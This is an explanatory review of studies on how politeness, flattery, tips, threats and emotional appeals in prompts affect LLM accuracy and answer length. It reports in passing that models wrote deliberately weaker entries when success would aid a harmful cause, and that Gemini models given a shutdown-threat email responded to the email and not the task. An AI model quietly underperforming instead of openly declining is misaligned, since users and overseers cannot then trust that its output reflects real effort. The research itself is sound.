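
### Open questions

Tone might affect longer answers in ways that exam questions don't show. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared five tones on open questions, such as how quantum entanglement works, in English, Hindi and Spanish. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by averaging eight automatic measures, including grammar, readability, conciseness and how closely each sentence relates to the next. None of the eight measures checks whether the answer is true.

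In English, the best tone varied across the five models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with friendly politeness, Gemini-Pro with condescension, Llama 3 with a blunt challenge, and GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat with a plain command. Averaged over the five models, plain commands scored 0.63 and friendly requests 0.60, the lowest of the five tones. In Spanish, all five models scored highest with the blunt challenge. In Hindi, the best tone again varied by model.

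Mehta and colleagues report that politeness can improve quality by up to 11%. That figure seems to come from the earlier part of a conversation, not from the tone of the question. Llama 3 averaged 0.639 in English after a series of polite prompts and 0.578 after rude ones. The other four models also scored higher after polite prompts, but by smaller amounts. However, one of the eight measures in the score is the answer's similarity to the earlier questions, so changing those questions can change the score even if the answer is no better.

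*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) phrased more than 100 questions in neutral, positive and negative ways. The negative versions usually drew neutral or positive replies and rarely negative ones. On politics, medical ethics and other sensitive subjects, the tone of the question made almost no difference.

### Tone and the length of answers

Companies that use models through an API usually pay for each token, a word or piece of a word, so longer answers cost more. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) measured the accuracy and length of answers to prompts in seven tones, from flattery to threat. They used 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, and ran each combination of model and tone ten times. In every run, they instructed the models to reason step by step before choosing an answer.

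They kept the added wording to between 18 and 25 words in every tone, including the neutral one, which is an improvement on the earlier studies. But most of the additions also contained an instruction about how to answer. Each cell below gives the accuracy and the average number of tokens in the answer:

| Tone | Instruction in the added wording | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
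|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | none | 88.63%, 291 | 86.30%, 1,373 | 89.21%, 928 | 86.84%, 1,943 |
| Very polite | none | 88.47%, 286 | 86.31%, 1,379 | 88.49%, 895 | 86.49%, 1,979 |
| Polite | evaluate the question carefully | 88.70%, 277 | 86.18%, 1,366 | 89.00%, 939 | 87.72%, 2,195 |
| Neutral | provide a single letter | 87.84%, 270 | 86.37%, 1,216 | 90.12%, 800 | 88.25%, 1,222 |
| Rude | no extra text, answer immediately | 89.04%, 223 | 86.79%, 1,199 | 87.65%, 725 | 85.26%, 1,652 |
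| Very rude | no commentary, answer right now | 88.16%, 261 | 86.98%, 1,278 | 87.74%, 798 | 85.96%, 1,822 |
| Threat | answer instantly | 88.72%, 261 | 86.91%, 1,234 | 88.56%, 942 | 87.02%, 1,605 |

Accuracy varied by about one point for the two OpenAI models and by 2.5 to 3 points for the two Gemini models. Length varied much more. The shortest average was 13% below the longest for GPT-5-nano, 23% below for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 44% below for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

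The 44% difference between the polite and neutral prompts probably has little to do with manners. The polite prompt asked the model to evaluate the question carefully, while the neutral one asked for a single letter. The rude prompt produced the shortest answers from three of the four models, but it also told them not to give any extra text. A polite request for brevity might have had the same effect. The experiment can't separate the effect of tone from that of the length instruction, because it had no polite prompt that asked for a short answer and no rude prompt that didn't specify length.

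The request for speed may also explain some of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 25 questions right with the neutral prompt but wrong with the rude one. The overall gap was 17 questions, so it must have done the reverse on 8. Kumar and Dobariya found that in about 20 of the 25 cases, the model picked a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut in its reasoning. One physics question was about an object launched from a moving truck. With the rude prompt, the model applied a standard formula, treated the truck's speed as irrelevant and got the answer wrong in 435 tokens. With the neutral prompt, it worked through the full calculation in more than 10,000 tokens and got it right.

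*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath, 2025) avoided this problem by changing only how polite each prompt was. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote 15,961 English prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, giving each one the opposite tone. For example, "Can you please find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder?" became "Find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder." The two versions could differ in length by no more than five tokens.

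In this study, polite prompts got slightly shorter answers. GPT-4-Turbo's answers averaged 483 tokens with courtesy and 496 without it. Adjusted for prompt length, the difference was 14 tokens, or about 3%. In a follow-up, 401 people each rated the quality of one answer from a set of 20 pairs, and there was no clear difference in their ratings (5.3 out of 7 for polite prompts and 5.4 for the others). About four fifths of the original prompts had no courtesy, so most of the polite versions were rewrites by GPT-4-Turbo. If the rewriting made some prompts clearer, that could account for part of the small difference in length.

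Longer conversations also suggest that rudeness alone doesn't make answers shorter. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) simulated 18,000 conversations in which one model played a person following a recipe and another played the assistant. It based four of the five user styles on 30 conversations with real people. Impolite users received wordy answers, with up to 48% fewer pieces of information per unit of energy than answers to polite users.

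Reply length differed most between users who showed interest and users who typed little more than "next". Interested users got replies up to 90% longer, with up to 38% more information. They also asked more questions, so the replies may have been longer because there was more to answer.

### Flattery

Many studies of politeness provide little evidence about flattery, which involves praising the model as well as being courteous. Yin and colleagues concluded that models don't necessarily welcome "excessive flattery", but their politest prompt contained no praise.

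The July 2026 study of tone and length allows a fairly clean comparison of flattery and politeness, because neither its flattering prompt nor its very polite one included an instruction about length. The flattering prompt called the model a "flawless, brilliant system" with "infinite wisdom". Compared with the very polite prompt, it changed accuracy by less than a point in all four models and length by less than 4%.

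Dobariya and Kumar had found a much larger effect two months earlier. Their follow-up also tested seven tones on the 570-question set with the same four models. One of their flattering prompts told the model that it was the smartest the user had known and was "never wrong". Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy fell from 70.9% with no added wording to 60.5% with flattery, which meant 59 fewer correct answers. A test that compared the answers question by question, not run by run, found that chance was very unlikely to explain the drop. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, while that of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed by half a point or less.

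Dobariya and Kumar suggest that flattery pushes a model toward agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. That explanation is hard to apply here because the user expressed no opinion about the answer. Threats also lowered the accuracy of the same two models, so the cause may be something the flattering and threatening prompts shared, such as the two or three extravagant sentences that each added and the neutral prompt did not. Testing placebo sentences would have shown whether the praise itself lowered accuracy.

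Flattery may have more influence when the model is giving a judgment that it could soften. The nearest evidence is the sycophancy experiment by Patel and colleagues, in which joy and encouragement generally drew more positive feedback than anger or insecurity, though neither joy nor encouragement is quite the same as praise.

### What holds across the studies

The two 2026 Penn State studies used the same models and the same set of questions, so they show how far a result about tone depends on the rest of the prompt. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with each study's neutral prompt:

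| Model | Very rude, May | Very rude, July | Flattery, May | Flattery, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | −4.4 | +0.6 | −4.3 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.6 | −2.4 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −3.9 | −2.3 | −10.4 | −1.4 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did worse with both tones in both studies. For the other models, the direction of the effect often reversed when the researchers changed the wording. The July prompts also told the models to reason step by step, while the May prompts apparently asked for just a letter. That may be why flattery hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite much less in July, since a model that works through a question has more chance to recover from a distracting introduction.

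The most consistent finding is that rudeness rarely improves accuracy and sometimes lowers it. Abusive prompts caused the largest losses in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, though refusals may explain much of Llama 2's. Among newer models, Llama 4 Scout lost about two points on humanities questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lost two to four points on the mixed set. Tone has had no consistent effect on GPT-4o's accuracy. Ordinary courtesy does not reliably change accuracy in any of these models.

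The length of an answer depends mainly on what the prompt requests. When only the politeness of the prompt changed, GPT-4-Turbo's answers to everyday requests became about 3% shorter, while GPT-4's summaries became about 10% longer. These results come from different models and tasks, and they don't show that politeness generally makes answers longer or shorter.

The effect of tone changes direction with the wording, which is a problem for the simplest version of the imitation account. In that version, a polite prompt steers the model toward more credible writing and so toward better answers. If that effect were strong, politeness should have raised accuracy fairly consistently. The inconsistency also weakens the argument from resemblance, because there is very little pattern for the effect of a promised tip to resemble.

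## Do tips and threats have the same effects?

Promised tips and threats affect accuracy about as little as pleas and insults do. On the same exam questions, most models scored nearly the same whether the prompt offered $1,000, threatened a punch or mentioned the user's career. Effects were clearer on open-ended tasks, where a promised reward made answers slightly worse and changed their length. GPT-4o, for example, gave shorter answers when promised a reward and longer ones when encouraged. The popular belief that tipping works comes largely from two tests from December 2023, both too small and too loosely controlled to support it.

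### The first tipping test

Theia Vogel, the programmer known as thebes, made the joke about tipping. According to Mauran's *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*, another user then wondered whether a tip would improve the answers, so Vogel tried it. Vogel asked for the code for a simple convnet, a kind of neural network often used to recognize images, and added a sentence refusing to tip, offering $20 for a perfect solution or offering $200 for one. Vogel then averaged the length of five answers to each version. Compared with the baseline, answers were 11% longer with the $200 offer, 6% longer with the $20 offer and 2% shorter with the refusal.

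Five answers per version are too few to establish differences of this size. If the length of ChatGPT's answers to this request had a standard deviation of 15%, two sets of five answers to the same prompt would differ in average length by 11% or more about a quarter of the time. Vogel also used only one coding request, and a different request might have given a different result.

Both tip offers also asked for a "perfect solution", while the refusal to tip did not. That request alone could produce a longer answer, and Vogel did not test it without a tip offer.

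The test measured only length, but Windows Central claimed in its headline that tipping made ChatGPT's answers more accurate. Mauran also asked for the best films of 2023 and got two top-ten lists when she offered a $200 tip and one when she didn't. Readers would disagree about whether the second list was useful or padding.

### How tipping became a "45% improvement"

Later that month, Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen (2023) published 26 recommendations for writing prompts in *Principled Instructions Are All You Need for Questioning LLaMA-1/2, GPT-3.5/4*. These included promising a tip "for a better solution", telling the model that it would be penalized, and leaving out "please" and "thank you" if the user wanted a concise answer. Citing the paper's charts, Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* reported improvements of 45% for the tip and 5%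 for dropping courtesy.

These percentages seem to be the share of questions on which raters thought a recommendation improved the answer. For each recommendation, Bsharat and colleagues chose 20 questions, collected one answer to each with the recommendation and one without, and had people compare the two. The paper defines the score as a percentage increase in quality, but it also describes the top-scoring recommendation as having improved every question. If the score is a share of questions, 45% means that nine of the 20 answers were better, and 5% means that one was. It doesn't mean that the answers became 45% better or more accurate.

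Better answers on nine out of 20 questions would not be impressive, because a model's answers vary somewhat even when the prompt stays the same. If Bsharat and colleagues had collected two answers to each plain prompt, raters would have preferred the second on some questions too, or on about half the questions if they could never declare a tie. The paper has no such control, and its score leaves out the questions on which the new answer was worse.

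Nearly everything the team tried appeared to work, including repeating a word several times. Quality improved by about 50% on average across the models, so if the 45% for tipping comes from the same measure, tipping did slightly worse than the average recommendation. The revised prompts could also change the task. In one published example, the revised prompt asked for "differing viewpoints" on climate change, and the team presented the answer that included them as an improvement.

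OpenAI's own advice on prompting did not include tips at the time, as Search Engine Journal pointed out.

### Money, world peace and a threat of death

In early 2024, a blogger tried to answer this question with a task that a computer could score exactly. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write a story of exactly 200 characters about AI, Taylor Swift, McDonald's and beach volleyball. This is hard for a language model because it writes in tokens, which vary in length, so it can't easily count characters.

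The blogger generated 100 stories for each version of the prompt. The score was the average squared error, so a story 50 characters too long counted for 2,500 and one 100 characters too long counted for 10,000. A few very long stories could give a prompt a bad score even if most of its stories were close to the limit.

The nine rewards included tips of $500 and $1,000 and a bonus of $100,000. The other six were concert tickets, world peace, a proud mother, true love, entry into Heaven and a lifetime supply of chocolate. The nine penalties included fines, a large debt, death, illness, dismissal from a job and abandonment by friends. Including rewards with emotional or moral appeal meant the experiment could show whether money had a special effect.

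Tips and threats did not seem to have the same effects. Of the nine rewards, the promise of world peace gave the lowest error. The $500 tip and the $100,000 bonus did better than no offer at all, but the $1,000 tip produced stories that were longer on average. The promise of a proud mother did not help. Among the penalties, a $1,000 fine did best, and a threat of death worked better in capital letters than in ordinary type.

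Most of these differences could be due to chance. The blogger compared story lengths under each inducement with those under the plain prompt, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers plausibly come from the same distribution. Only a few comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold. With 18 inducements, about one would pass even if none had any effect.

The blogger next generated 30 stories for each of the 100 combinations of a reward, or none, with a penalty, or none. To guard against picking a winner by luck, the blogger then retested the six best combinations in a fresh run of 200 stories. The winner promised true love for success and threatened the loss of all friends for failure. Its stories were closer to 200 characters long than those from the plain prompt, but the statistical tests still did not firmly support the idea that inducements in general have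 an effect.

In a final test, of quality, GPT-4 wrote a short news article under each of the 100 combinations and also rated how likely each article was to need no editing. The scores had no visible pattern. The highest-rated article came from combining the proud mother with the threat of dismissal, though both had done poorly in the length test, and an article written with no inducement was also rated among the best. With only one article per combination, the test could not have detected a modest effect. The blogger judged the results inconclusive.

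### Tips and threats on exam questions

The largest published test of tips and threats on hard exam questions is reported in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), by the Wharton group that had earlier compared "Please" with "I order you". The group used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. They asked each question 25 times with each prompt on five models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini.

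The researchers compared a plain prompt with eight others, including two that offered a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars for a correct answer. Three threatened to kick a puppy, punch the model or report it to human resources if the answer was wrong. One used the familiar sentence about the user's career. Another was an email saying that the model would be shut down unless it got the question right in all 100 trials.

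The last prompt cast the model as an expert who was pretending to be an AI and needed money for their mother's cancer treatment. In this story, the expert's predecessor had been killed for not checking their work, and the expert would be paid $1 billion for succeeding.

None of the eight prompts improved accuracy across the models. Each was compared with the plain prompt on five models, which gave 40 comparisons per set of questions, and about two of those 40 would look significant by chance. Five were significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, so some of the effects were probably real. All but one of these 15 involved a Gemini model. None of the prompts significantly changed the accuracy of GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini on either set.

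The shutdown email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on the engineering questions, because the models often responded to the email instead of answering the question. This result is weak evidence about threats themselves, since a long, pleasant email might have been just as distracting.

The story about the sick mother produced the only notable gain, raising Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the engineering questions by nearly ten percentage points. The prompt combined a payment with an illness, a death, an expert role and an instruction to complete the task fully, so the experiment can't show which part helped. The payment alone probably didn't cause the gain, because the trillion-dollar tip produced no comparable improvement.

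Meincke and colleagues also emphasize large changes on single questions. On GPQA, the biggest gain was 36 percentage points and the biggest loss was 28. On the engineering questions, the biggest gain was 28 points and the biggest loss was 35. They conclude that added wording can greatly affect performance on a particular question, but that nobody can predict which one.

Chance could account for much of this. A gain of 36 points means nine more correct answers out of 25. If a model normally gets a question right half the time, chance alone will produce a gain that large in a little under 1% of comparisons, and the study included almost 8,000 single-question comparisons on GPQA. The team's earlier study of politeness, with 100 trials per question, is stronger evidence that wording affects answers to individual questions.

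The practical advice from Meincke and colleagues is to write simple, clear instructions and avoid additions that might confuse the model.

### Rewards and encouragement on open-ended tasks

Exam questions leave a model little room to vary how thoroughly it works. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 1,305 tasks, most of which leave plenty of room, such as writing stories, planning, summarizing and brainstorming. They put either one of ten motivational messages or no message before each task. The monetary message said the model would earn $1,000 for completing the task successfully. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, and the team averaged the ratings.

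This is the best direct comparison of promised money with emotional wording, because every model did the same tasks under every message. Each cell gives the change in the length of the answer and the change in its rating, compared with no message:

| Model | Encouragement | Guilt | $1,000 reward | Loss of money | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +4%, −0.08 | +3%, −0.09 | −10%, −0.28 | +17%, −0.13 | −24%, −0.45 |
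| GPT-4o mini | −2%, −0.07 | +4%, −0.03 | −1%, −0.09 | +7%, −0.02 | −17%, −0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −17%, −0.16 | −7%, −0.08 | −14%, −0.28 | −8%, −0.63 | −42%, −1.53 |
| Mistral 7B | −1%, −0.01 | −2%, 0.00 | −3%, −0.10 | +4%, −0.04 | −6%, −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1%, +0.01 | −8%, −0.18 | +9%, −0.09 | +11%, −0.11 | −23%, −0.22 |

The promise of $1,000 lowered the average rating of each of the five models, by amounts too large to be chance but small on a seven-point scale. It lengthened only Gemini's answers. It shortened GPT-4o's by 10%, although Vogel had reported that a smaller tip lengthened the answers of an earlier version of ChatGPT by 11%.

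Threatening the model with a loss of money made answers longer for four of the five models, while threatening it with punishment made them shorter for all five. The threat of punishment also lowered quality the most. Llama 3.1's average rating fell from 5.28 to 3.75, perhaps because the threat led it to refuse some tasks. Up to 239 of the tasks were ones a model should refuse or could not physically carry out, so a change in how often models refused could affect both length and quality.

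Almost every message lowered the ratings at least slightly, and the experiment had no placebo sentence, so it can't show that money itself was responsible. This matters less when comparing one message with another, since both conditions included an added message. The $1,000 reward lowered GPT-4o's quality ratings over three times as much as encouragement did.

Nahum and colleagues also gave the models a choice between two tasks and promised $1,000 for completing one of them. The models picked the paid task 81% of the time on average, compared with about 50% expected without the promise. Mistral picked it 95% of the time, but its answers were slightly shorter and worse under the same promise. An offer can evidently influence which task a model picks without improving the work. The models may also have treated the offer as a hint about which task the user cared about, which would make the paid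 task a sensible choice even if they weren't pursuing the money.

### Promised donations and a plain exhortation

Researchers may have been offering models the wrong reward, since a model has no use for $1,000. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first ranked what each of seven models preferred by having it choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The rankings were consistent enough to predict about 94% of the choices that the team had left out when making them.

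The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three other language models, which could not see the promise, compared entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly with entries written for one it ranked low. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties, which is indistinguishable from chance.

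An exhortation had a large effect on the same models and kinds of task. Both prompts in this comparison promised funding for a children's hospital, but one also stressed the importance of the competition and the need to perform well. Entries written with the exhortation won 76.8% of the time, with a clear advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

Some of that advantage may come from length, because the judges tended to prefer longer entries. The exhortation lengthened essays by about 17 words, grant abstracts by 14 and failure reports by 66. But the independent ratings also improved on points such as the depth of an essay's argument and the fluency of a translation, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

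The exhortation is only partly an emotional appeal, because it also tells the model to do well. The comparison therefore shows that directly demanding good work can succeed where promising an outcome fails, but not that emotion was responsible. Changing one word also had some effect. Entries won 61% of the time when the prompt called the model "world-class" at the task rather than "skilled".

The promised outcome did affect the models' work. When Zhou and Ackerman promised that success would benefit a harmful cause, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause, even after the team removed outright refusals. But promising a more attractive outcome did not improve the entries.

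### Size and direction

The Wharton experiment tested tips and an emotional appeal on the same models and questions, so their effects on accuracy can be compared directly. Neither had a meaningful overall effect. One of the few significant differences was on GPQA, where the career sentence changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by four percentage points.

In Nahum and colleagues' experiment on open-ended tasks, the reward and the emotional appeals usually lowered quality slightly, but by different amounts. Averaged over the five models, the $1,000 reward lowered it by 0.19 points, guilt by 0.08 and encouragement by 0.07.

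Encouragement and the reward often affected answer length differently. Encouragement lengthened GPT-4o's answers, while the reward shortened them. Gemini's answers grew longer with the reward but hardly changed with encouragement. Only Llama 3.1 clearly wrote less with each. Anyone who bases an argument on the similarity between tips and emotional appeals has to explain these differences, which appeared in the most direct test.

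Tips are harder to compare with courtesy and insults, because the Penn State studies of tone offered no tips and the Wharton study of tips included no polite or insulting prompts. Most effects on accuracy were small in all of these studies, but the Penn State and Wharton studies used different questions and mostly different models, so they can't show whether a model that does worse with insults also does worse with tips.

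### Larger promises and stronger feelings

If money worked as an incentive, larger tips might help more. Vogel's results fit this pattern, but the difference between the $20 and $200 offers could easily be due to chance. In the blogger's length test, $500 did better than $1,000. In the Wharton study, raising the tip from $1,000 to a trillion dollars gave no meaningful improvement, though a trillion dollars may be too absurd to be a fair test of a larger incentive.

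*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* used a cleaner design, adding the same sentence offering a tip to every prompt and changing only the amount, from $1 to $10, $100 and $1,000. A further version included a refusal to tip. The models were GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, with randomness set to zero. This isolates the effect of the amount, but it can't show whether a stronger emotional appeal would work the same way.

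Zhou and Ackerman measured the size of a promise by how much each model preferred the outcome. The models did not write better essays as the gap between two promised outcomes grew, or as a single outcome became more attractive. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference either.

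Stronger emotional wording has not improved accuracy in the tests so far. Changing "I am sad" to "I am extremely sad" either made no difference to accuracy on medical questions or lowered it slightly. None of these experiments raised both the size of a tip and the strength of an emotion in the same model on the same questions, so we don't know whether increasing one has the same effect as increasing the other.

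One possible reason for the weak response to tips is that they add nothing to the goal already in the prompt. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) suggests this in a study of AI agents in six simulated settings. In four of them, the incentive only restated something the agent was already supposed to achieve, for example by announcing how its performance would be measured, and it had little effect on behavior. A tip for a correct answer is similar, since the user has already asked for a correct answer. This explanation does not apply to incentives built into the rules, such as a penalty subtracted from the agent's result.

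### Length, style and accuracy

Tips and emotional appeals both affect the form of an answer more readily than its correctness. Nahum and colleagues measured form and quality on the same answers and found that the two could move in opposite directions. With the $1,000 reward, Gemini's answers were 9% longer and GPT-4o rated them higher for effort, but their overall rating fell. If the experiment had measured only length, tipping would have seemed to work.

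Promising praise for a particular kind of answer can also affect style. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B mathematical questions with prompts that promised praise either for caution or for confident, concise answers. The model hedged in three or four of 24 answers with the cautious prompt and in one with the confident prompt. At a medium level of reasoning, it got 15 questions right with each prompt. At a high level, it got 19 right with the cautious prompt and 16 with the confident one, a gap that could easily be chance. Because the prompts also described the sort of answer wanted, the model may have changed its style to follow that instruction.

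The same difficulty affects much of the evidence on length. In the studies of tone, most large changes in length accompanied explicit requests to be brief or careful. Many tip prompts also include requests for a "perfect" or "better" solution. Nahum and colleagues avoided those words in their monetary message and asked only for successful completion, and money lengthened the answers of only one model in five.

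No single experiment shows how tips and emotional appeals affect both length and accuracy. The Wharton study tested both on the same exam questions but reported accuracy, while Nahum and colleagues measured length on open-ended tasks that were rated rather than marked against an answer key. An experiment to fill this gap would need to record both length and accuracy on questions with known answers, and include a placebo sentence.

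### Whether the same questions change

Two prompts could have the same average effect while helping with entirely different questions. If the effects of a tip and a plea had the same cause, we would expect both prompts to improve answers to many of the same questions and worsen answers to many of the same others. That overlap would be much better evidence of similarity than two averages near zero.

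The experiment by Belotti and colleagues shows that apparent patterns can be uninformative. When they broke down their results by model and task, promised pay raised some scores and lowered others, often for the same model. Most of the changes were within ten percentage points, or two answers out of 20. When the instructions told the model that it was a human participant, the gains and losses from pay did not systematically resemble those under the ordinary instructions, as one would expect if most of them were chance. The study didn't test emotional appeals, so it can't show whether they would have affected the same tasks.

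The Wharton study tested all five models with the career sentence and both tips on the same 298 exam questions. To find out whether these sentences have the same effects, an analyst could calculate how much each one changed the success rate on each question and check whether the changes were correlated.

That calculation is biased if the analyst subtracts the same plain-prompt score from both results, because an unlucky run with the plain prompt will make both the tip and the plea look helpful on that question. Even if neither sentence had any effect, the two sets of changes would have a correlation of about 0.5. To avoid this, the analyst would need to split the plain-prompt trials into two halves and use one half for each comparison. With only 12 or 13 trials in each half, the results for single questions would be noisy, so a convincing test would probably need at least as many trials per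 question as the courtesy study had.

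## How could learning from human text produce these effects?

If models imitate human text, a plea or an offer of a tip changes the kind of exchange a prompt resembles, and the model answers as people tend to in that kind of exchange. This should affect the length and style of answers more than their accuracy, which roughly matches the experiments. But the explanation also requires that pleas and promises of payment tend to precede fuller answers in human text, and studies of real requests only partly support this. Higher pay often goes with longer answers, but less clearly with better ones. On the programming site Stack Overflow, emotional questions do worse than neutral ones.

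### How an added sentence changes the prediction

A request for a Python function could come from a work email, a textbook exercise or a casual chat, and each would normally lead to a different sort of answer. A good text predictor therefore has to estimate what kind of exchange it is seeing, and which answers are likely in each kind. If z stands for a kind of exchange, the two estimates combine like this:

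P(answer | prompt) = sum over kinds z of P(z | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, z)

The vertical bar means "given". For each kind of exchange, the predictor multiplies the chance that the prompt belongs to that kind by the chance of the answer in exchanges of that kind. It then adds up the results for all the kinds. The formula describes what a model's predictions would look like if it had learned the patterns in its training text perfectly. A real model contains no list of kinds and doesn't carry out this sum explicitly.

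Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of programming requests belong to careful exchanges and 70% to casual ones. Long answers appear in 60% of careful exchanges and 30% of casual ones. With no other clue, the chance of a long answer is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 39%.

The user now adds a sentence saying that the answer matters to their career. If such pleas appear in 30% of careful requests but only 10% of casual ones, then out of 1,000 requests, 90 of the 300 careful ones and 70 of the 700 casual ones would contain a plea. A request with a plea therefore has a 90 in 160 chance (56%) of being careful. The chance of a long answer becomes 0.56 × 0.6 + 0.44 × 0.3, or about 47%. The whole increase comes from the higher chance that the exchange is a careful one.

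The same calculation can apply to tips. If promises of payment were also three times as common in careful exchanges, a tip would raise the chance of a long answer to 47% too, and the two effects would have the same cause. If they were only half as common there, perhaps because people who offer strangers $200 online are usually joking, a tip would lower the chance to about 35%. The account can therefore explain why a promised $1,000 shortened GPT-4o's answers while encouragement lengthened them. Its weakness is that it could have explained the reverse equally well. Without figures for how often each sentence precedes long answers in human text, it makes few firm predictions about which sentences will lengthen answers and which will shorten them.

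The imitation account also predicts how a plea would affect accuracy. Suppose the model would answer a factual question correctly 82% of the time in a careful exchange and 78% of the time in a casual one. The same plea would raise its accuracy from 79.2% to about 80.3%. The better experiments typically found gains of about one percentage point. If the model had never learned the fact, it would do equally badly in both kinds of exchange, and the plea would make no difference. Larger gains are possible when a fuller answer includes working that helps the model reach the solution.

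Most people use assistants whose prompts and training already suggest a careful exchange, so an added sentence has less effect. If the chance of a careful exchange started at 95% in the example, the plea would raise the chance of a long answer only from 58.5% to 59.5%.

An added sentence can also affect the answer without changing the kind of exchange. This may be why the simulated users with rash plans got warmer replies when they expressed distress.

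### Pleas in real requests

The 30% and 10% in the example are made up, and no one seems to have published measurements of the real figures for a model's training text. Studies of online communities are the best substitute.

On the Reddit forum Random Acts of Pizza, people ask strangers to buy them a pizza. Because they all ask for the same thing and offer nothing tangible in return, the forum is a good place to study how requests are worded. Althoff, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2014), in *How to Ask for a Favor*, analyzed 5,728 requests, about a quarter of which succeeded. Requests that described trouble with money or work did better than those about parties or cravings. According to their statistical model, a 50-word request had a 9.8% chance of success if it was about a craving and a 19.4% chance if it was about work and money problems.

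Positive or negative feeling in the text had no reliable association with success once the team took the other factors into account. Of 19 politeness features, only gratitude had such an association. People on this forum seem to respond more to a stated need than to an expressed emotion. If models have learned the same pattern, a sentence about the user's career should affect their responses more than one about the user's mood.

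Requests that promised to pass the kindness on later were also more likely to succeed. Of the successful users who made this promise, only 9.9% had given someone a pizza in the period studied, compared with 5.9% of all successful users. A text predictor could therefore learn that a promise precedes help even if people rarely keep it. We can't tell from this forum whether pleas get better answers, because the only outcome was whether the user received a pizza.

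Questions on Stack Overflow are closer to what people ask of language models, and the evidence there suggests the opposite. Calefato, Lanubile and Novielli (2018), in *How to ask for technical help?*, studied more than 87,000 questions and counted a question as successful if the asker accepted one of the answers. Successful questions tended to be short, include code, use few capital letters and have a neutral emotional style. The site's best-known contributor advises against even greetings and sign-offs, and moderators tend to delete them.

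A model that had learned only from Stack Overflow should therefore write slightly worse code after a plea. In the programming experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o wrote better code when the prompt described an emergency that put someone's job at risk. Models also learn from many other kinds of text, so this result doesn't refute the imitation account. But its defenders need to say which human writing taught the models to associate emergencies with better code.

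### Politeness in real requests

In human text, a reader can learn more from a request's politeness about the person asking than about the answer that will follow. For *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (2013), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues had people rate the politeness of more than 10,000 requests from Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. They trained a program on these ratings and used it to score about 400,000 requests. On Stack Overflow, people who had asked a question wrote more politely than those who replied to it. Among askers, those with high reputations were slightly less polite than those with low ones.

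The study didn't measure the quality of replies, so it can't show whether courtesy gets better answers. But it gives some reason to doubt that politeness steers a model toward more credible writing, because experts on Stack Overflow are slightly blunter than beginners, if reputation is any guide to expertise.

The position of "please" also affected how polite a request seemed. Raters found requests with "please" in the middle, such as "Could you please say more", more polite than average. They found requests that began with it, such as "Please do not remove warnings", less polite than average, presumably because these are commands. The courteous prompt in the Wharton study began "Please answer the following question", which is also phrased as a command, so it may have been a weaker test of politeness than it seemed.

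### Payment in real requests

An experiment at Google Answers came close to testing a tip prompt on people. Users of this service, which closed in 2006, paid researchers to answer their questions. For *Knowledge Market Design*, Chen, Ho and Kim (2008) posted 100 real library reference questions there in 2005. They priced a quarter at $20, a quarter at $30, and the rest at $20 with a sentence promising a $10 tip, which in half of these cases depended on a satisfactory answer. Trained raters judged the quality of the 75 answers that the team could analyze.

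The promised tip had no significant effect on length or quality, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful one. The estimated effect of a $10 tip was about 170 extra words, with a margin of error of more than 400 words.

As far as Chen and colleagues knew, nobody on Google Answers had ever promised a tip in advance, though users sometimes tipped after getting a good answer. So at least on this site, human text contained almost no examples of the pattern that a tip prompt supposedly triggers.

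A posted price is a much more common way to offer money for an answer, and higher prices often go with longer answers. In a sample of 125 ordinary questions from Google Answers, each extra dollar was associated with about 13 more words, but not with better answers. Among the 75 experimental questions, price had no significant effect on length or quality.

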